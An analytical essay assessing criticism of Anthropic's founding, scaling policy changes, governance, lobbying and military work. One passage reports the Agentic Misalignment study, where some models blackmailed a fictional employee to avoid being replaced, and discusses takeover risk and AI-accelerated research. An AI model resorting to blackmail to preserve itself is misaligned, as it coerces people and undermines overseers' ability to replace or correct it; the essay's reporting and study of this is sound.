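
Tallinn defended his investment in the comments under Ellen's essay. His policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Amodei and his colleagues would have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms, because well-known AI founders have no trouble finding money. He believes they turned to investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He also pointed out that he can give away more when he is richer, and that his giving matters more if AI progresses quickly.

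Ellen largely accepted that venture capitalists would have stepped in. He still thought the safety community should have tried to prevent another such company from starting. He also worried that investors find it harder to criticise a company once they own part of it, and suggested that investors publish their concerns before investing, so that engineers considering joining could read them.

Tallinn conceded that an investment signals approval, and said this had made him hesitate at the time. He also acknowledged that sympathetic investors might have helped Anthropic recruit. This could easily have done more harm than the money he invested, since the company could get money elsewhere but needed people who cared about safety to trust it.

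Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong writer, had turned down a chance to invest for much the same reason. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour. Tallinn said the criticism was fair if investors should ask which policy everyone like them ought to follow. Dai did not rely on that argument, because he doubts that we can infer much about other people's choices from one person's. His reasons apply even if his money would have made no difference.

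Tallinn's policy may also fail when he needs the money most, because if AI moves fast, he may not be able to sell his shares in time. He admitted that the policy works poorly if timelines are very short. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024 by Ellen's count. But Tallinn named cryptocurrency prices as one influence on his giving, so the increase need not have come from his Anthropic investment. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion according to Nolan. A listing would let early investors sell, and Tallinn's returns could pay for a great deal of safety work. He agreed with Ellen that it is still an open question whether such work makes up for the extra competition.

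### Whether the research can succeed

Ellen and the commenter who defended early models eventually agreed on where they differ. The commenter expects successful alignment work to come from people who work closely with the most capable models. Ellen is strongly pessimistic about such practical work, and he called this difference their crux.

Ellen believes that nobody can ever keep AGI safe, which goes further than most critics' doubts. His claim is about fully autonomous AI over at least hundreds of years. He thinks such a system would keep changing itself in response to the world, and that no built-in method of control could detect and correct all the harmful effects as they accumulated. He also believes the changes would tend to produce an environment in which humans can't survive.

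The commenter answered that nobody can prove that a language model will use correct grammar either, yet it does so reliably. The comparison is limited because developers can see a model's grammatical mistakes and retrain it, but, as Carlsmith points out, they can't learn by trial and error from a failure that lets an AI take over. Still, the lack of a guarantee does not show that disaster is likely. To show that, Ellen needs his second belief, and the essay only links to the argument for it.

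Without the claim that alignment is impossible, Ellen can still argue that safety research has not yet compensated for the speed-up, but not that no amount of research could. Carlsmith and Hubinger, who do not assume that alignment is impossible, both think that nobody has an adequate plan. If they are right, extra years would be valuable, and whoever used them up needs a good reason. Ellen's objections to the plan for a lead also stand, since they don't depend on whether alignment is possible in principle.

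His claim that there was no groundbreaking safety progress "at or before Anthropic" is harder to defend without a definition of "groundbreaking". Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* is a good test. In a fictional scenario, the researchers gave models control of a company's email. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Some models resorted to blackmail. Blackmail still occurred in a version with no conflict between the model's goals and the company's, where it served only to keep the model running.

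Hubinger, posting on LessWrong as evhub, defended the study against complaints that it was unrealistic. One critic wrote new versions of the scenario and found that the results depended heavily on the instructions. The original prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the critic removed that passage from one of the new versions, the model no longer showed any sign of self-preservation in ten samples, though the original scenario apparently still produced blackmail without it. The study therefore shows that these models can behave this way under pressure, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

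This was useful work, and nobody could have done it with GPT-2. It gave people outside Anthropic a concrete example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical, but it did not solve the problem it found. In 2025 Anthropic also introduced constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous answers about subjects such as biological weapons. These filters come closer to solving the problem of misuse by people, but they do not give a model the right goals.

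Scaling has produced some reassuring evidence as well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger writes that he once put the chance of pretraining alone producing a model with dangerous goals of its own at 5 to 10 per cent. He lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent after much larger models continued to behave as predictors of text. Developers could not have learned this without building larger models.

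Neither result shows that the models had to be built early. Researchers could have run the same experiments on the same kinds of models a few years later and learned the same things. The need to study powerful models is a good reason for safety researchers to work where they are built, as Hubinger and Marks do, but it is not a reason to build them sooner. To justify the speed-up itself, Anthropic's founders have to rely on the overhang argument or on the claim that it matters who builds such models first.

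## Whether Anthropic kept racing after it was founded

Ellen argues that after Amodei's group founded Anthropic, they raced on capabilities even though they had led supporters to expect restraint (his third premise), and that their later conduct made things worse (his fourth).

### The promise not to push the frontier

For its safety research, Anthropic wanted models near the frontier, meaning close to the most capable AI models in existence at the time. *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) explained how the company hoped to build them without speeding up the field. Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities work, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for research instead of selling it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and other public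 models had narrowed.

Anthropic may well have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot by holding Claude back. But the document contains no promise about later releases, and Amodei seems to have gone further in private. Moskovitz, the early investor, believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, spoke with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, waiting for a competitor to move first. Mikhail Samin, who published a long case against Anthropic's leaders on the EA Forum in November 2025, reports that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, got the same impression as Moskovitz.

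A LessWrong commenter raised Moskovitz's belief with several Anthropic employees. Some replied that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to it, though it might have been the de facto strategy for a while. The commenter later regretted letting the matter drop, and listed six possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern may have read too much into Amodei's words, or Amodei may have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, chosen vague words to reassure an investor without binding himself, lied, or fooled himself. The commenter thought that even careless wording was serious from someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

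Three people gave similar accounts, so a pure misreading is unlikely, although Samin is unsure whether Gwern took the policy as a commitment. The record best fits a change of mind. In March 2024 Hubinger described a strategy of writing commitments into the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and then scaling and deploying within them. Samin says this replaced an earlier approach of thinking carefully about when to release models. Anthropic does not appear to have told the people who had relied on the earlier approach about the change. That is enough for Ellen's premise, which does not require Amodei to have lied.

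Samin suspects worse, and his best-documented example concerns severance agreements. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to promise not to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. After the practice became public in 2024, McCandlish, one of the founders, wrote that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the clauses. Neel Nanda, who had signed one of the agreements, replied that his had explicitly forbidden it, so McCandlish's public statement was inaccurate. One of Samin's readers still found coordinated deception extremely implausible, arguing that Anthropic is full of people who would quit over it. The reader thought biased beliefs, self-serving accounts and ordinary disorganisation were more likely.

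### From second-best to the front

In April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, TechCrunch reported on a leaked presentation to investors. Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best AI at the time. It expected training to take about 10²⁵ operations, roughly 30 times as many as GPT-3 had needed. It also predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Ellen complains that the safety community had to learn of this from a journalist. The plan was compatible with Anthropic's policy as Gwern had understood it, which restricted releases but not training. The prediction was harder to reconcile with that policy, because a company that expects the leaders to stay ahead permanently has a strong reason to try to lead.

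Ellen then cites three releases. In 2023 Claude could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as ChatGPT. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, became popular with programmers. In October 2024 Anthropic was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer's browser, though it worked poorly. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance, and that one could argue Anthropic had kept to its early commitments. He objects more to the direction of Anthropic's work, because he thinks safety researchers a decade earlier would have warned against building agents, connecting them to the internet and letting them write code.

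Ellen concedes too much about Opus. Anthropic announced that the model outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks, so by the company's own account it was no longer releasing only second-best models.

By late 2026 Anthropic had taken the lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equaled roughly four months of progress. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's next model had roughly tied it. The best public models might therefore have been only slightly less advanced if Anthropic had never existed, assuming that OpenAI would have worked as fast without a close rival. Ellen disputes that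 assumption.

### The speed-up in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying the pace of Anthropic's research. It had access to internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as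 the explanation. It adds that the speed-up may not extend to messier tasks that can't be graded automatically. METR also found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. It gave the same reason in 2023 for not publishing capabilities work, so that part of its early policy has survived.

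Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the S-1 prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

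Some outsiders thought the announcement was late. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) had already concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company had done so by July, but agreed that catastrophic risks from its models were low at that time. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the line by then.

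Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to monitor its own AI development more closely, do security research and test alignment more systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei himself urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Associated Press reported that he had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Chatbot subscribers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI and two other companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei's legal worry was therefore reasonable, but he would need a waiver only for a joint slowdown.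 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. In his reading, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that without this it will lose to its rivals.

Anthropic leads or nearly leads the field, its research is speeding up, and it intends to continue unless everyone stops together. This is much stronger evidence for Ellen's third premise than anything he had in 2025. Anthropic's defenders can still say that it gave METR access and allowed METR to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

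### Rules Anthropic wrote for itself

Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic competes on safety and draws its rivals into doing the same. The main tool for this was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Before 2026, the policy let Anthropic deploy a model only if its abilities fell well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. After the RSP came out, OpenAI and DeepMind published policies of their own, which is some evidence that the race to the top worked.

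Ellen complains that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It removed that promise in October 2024 and, according to Samin, acknowledged the change only in the notes to the next version, in March 2025. That May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards and concluded that it didn't, so the immediate danger was probably small. But the promise was meant to stop Anthropic from building a model before writing the safety standards for it.

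Samin found two more changes. Without announcing it, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Then, a week before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed ASL-3 so that the safeguards no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to systems that process the model's parameters.

In February 2026, Anthropic released its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far. The company gave up its pledge to stop training a model that had crossed a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

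Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is Daniela Amodei's husband, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A reader replied that Karnofsky was being inconsistent, since he had once welcomed such policies as a way to build consensus around conditional pausing. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

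Karnofsky is right about the wording, but in his defence he concedes much of Ellen's point. Christiano had argued in 2023 that these policies reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if safeguards were not ready. Without the pledge, that benefit is mostly gone. The executive also in effect admitted that the race to the top had not changed competitors' behaviour enough.

Version 3 does provide for published risk reports and outside reviews of them, and the reviews have been critical. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised its reliance on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Publishing such findings can embarrass Anthropic, but METR has no power to stop a release.

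### The trust and the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could in principle do what METR can't, because it chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Ellen argues that it has not used this power for safety. By 2025 it had appointed Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, both known for building technology companies, while Luke Muehlhauser, the board member closest to being an independent safety researcher, had left.

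The Anthropic employee who rejected Ellen's essay called it "simply false" that the company's leaders controlled board appointments. The employee said that the trust's special shares entitled it to elect a majority, that nobody could easily change this without its consent, and that the trustees received reports on new models before Anthropic released them. Another commenter accepted all this but doubted that the trust had much influence in practice, saying it had been slow to fill seats, had never used its right to a majority, and had chosen people without the time or expertise for serious oversight. The employee, who had spent about a decade on nonprofit boards and committees, thought it reasonable to wait for the right person.

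In early 2026, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. This gave the trust's choices four of the seven seats, with the Amodei siblings and the investor Yasmin Razavi holding the other three. The complaint that the trust had never taken its majority is therefore out of date, but the complaint about expertise still holds.

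Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust can elect and remove a majority of directors. It also describes a single share, held by the founders, that will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves the founders in charge indefinitely, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The employee was right about the trust's formal powers, but nothing in the public record shows how the trustees would act if the founders wanted to go ahead with something dangerous.

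### Lobbying

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. That threshold was ten times what Anthropic had planned for in its 2023 presentation. Anthropic declined to support the first version of the bill. It wanted the bill to hold companies liable for actual catastrophes rather than let the state sue before any harm had occurred, and to drop a proposed new agency. It argued that nobody yet knew which practices were best and that an inexperienced regulator might make bad ones mandatory. Ellen replies that aircraft and medical devices need approval before sale, and that AI companies ignored existing methods of risk management.

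Samin adds that Anthropic lobbied against whistleblower protections and rules on identifying customers, which mattered more to its investor Amazon than to Anthropic. By his count, legislators fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill. Samin acknowledges that most of Anthropic's competitors behaved worse.

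In his 2025 op-ed against a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, Amodei wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". Ellen reads this as an attempt to rule out anything as demanding as SB 1047. Samin points out that Amodei had asked the Senate for mandatory testing and audits two years earlier.

A week after Ellen's essay appeared, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047 that Newsom signed that month. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework even if nobody has been hurt, so Anthropic did eventually back a form of enforcement that doesn't wait for harm. But each company writes its own framework, and version 3 of the RSP showed that a company can rewrite a safety policy it no longer wants to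 follow.

Anthropic deserves less credit for its response to New York's RAISE Act. Clark warned that the bill could threaten smaller companies with multimillion-dollar fines, although it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on computation. Anthropic supported the amended version, which resembled SB 53. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Ellen's charge that Anthropic wants only weak rules is therefore too broad. The company has fairly consistently favoured laws that make companies disclose what they do, and resisted laws that let a regulator decide whether their practices are good enough.

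### Military contracts and costly risks

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, began offering Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon. Anthropic launched its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and soon afterwards won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Ellen fears that Claude will help select people to kill, and that Anthropic won't know, because the agencies use it on classified systems.

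Ellen also argues that Anthropic campaigns about biological weapons and Chinese authoritarianism but not about surveillance in the United States or autonomous warfare, because raising those issues would lose it customers. His supporting examples are weaker. He thinks Amodei warns about future job losses because automation appeals to investors, though such warnings also alarm the public. He faults Amodei for saying he did not know whether AI would raise or lower energy use overall. That answer was vague, but it hardly shows how Amodei would treat a larger danger.

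In early 2026 Anthropic did take a stand on both subjects Ellen had named. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, with mixed results at first.

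This clearly undercuts the claim that Anthropic avoids raising risks when doing so would hurt the company. The $200 million was small for a company of its size, but Anthropic also accepted heavy losses from a public fight with the government to keep two limits on how a customer could use Claude. Earlier the same week, version 3 of the RSP had taken effect, dropping a pledge that might have let competitors overtake Anthropic. A determination to stay at the frontier fits both decisions well, while commercial pressure alone doesn't explain them both.

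Ellen's more basic objection is to building systems for killing people at all, and the dispute does not answer it, because Anthropic still wanted to work with the military. Amodei opposed fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough to control them, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence.
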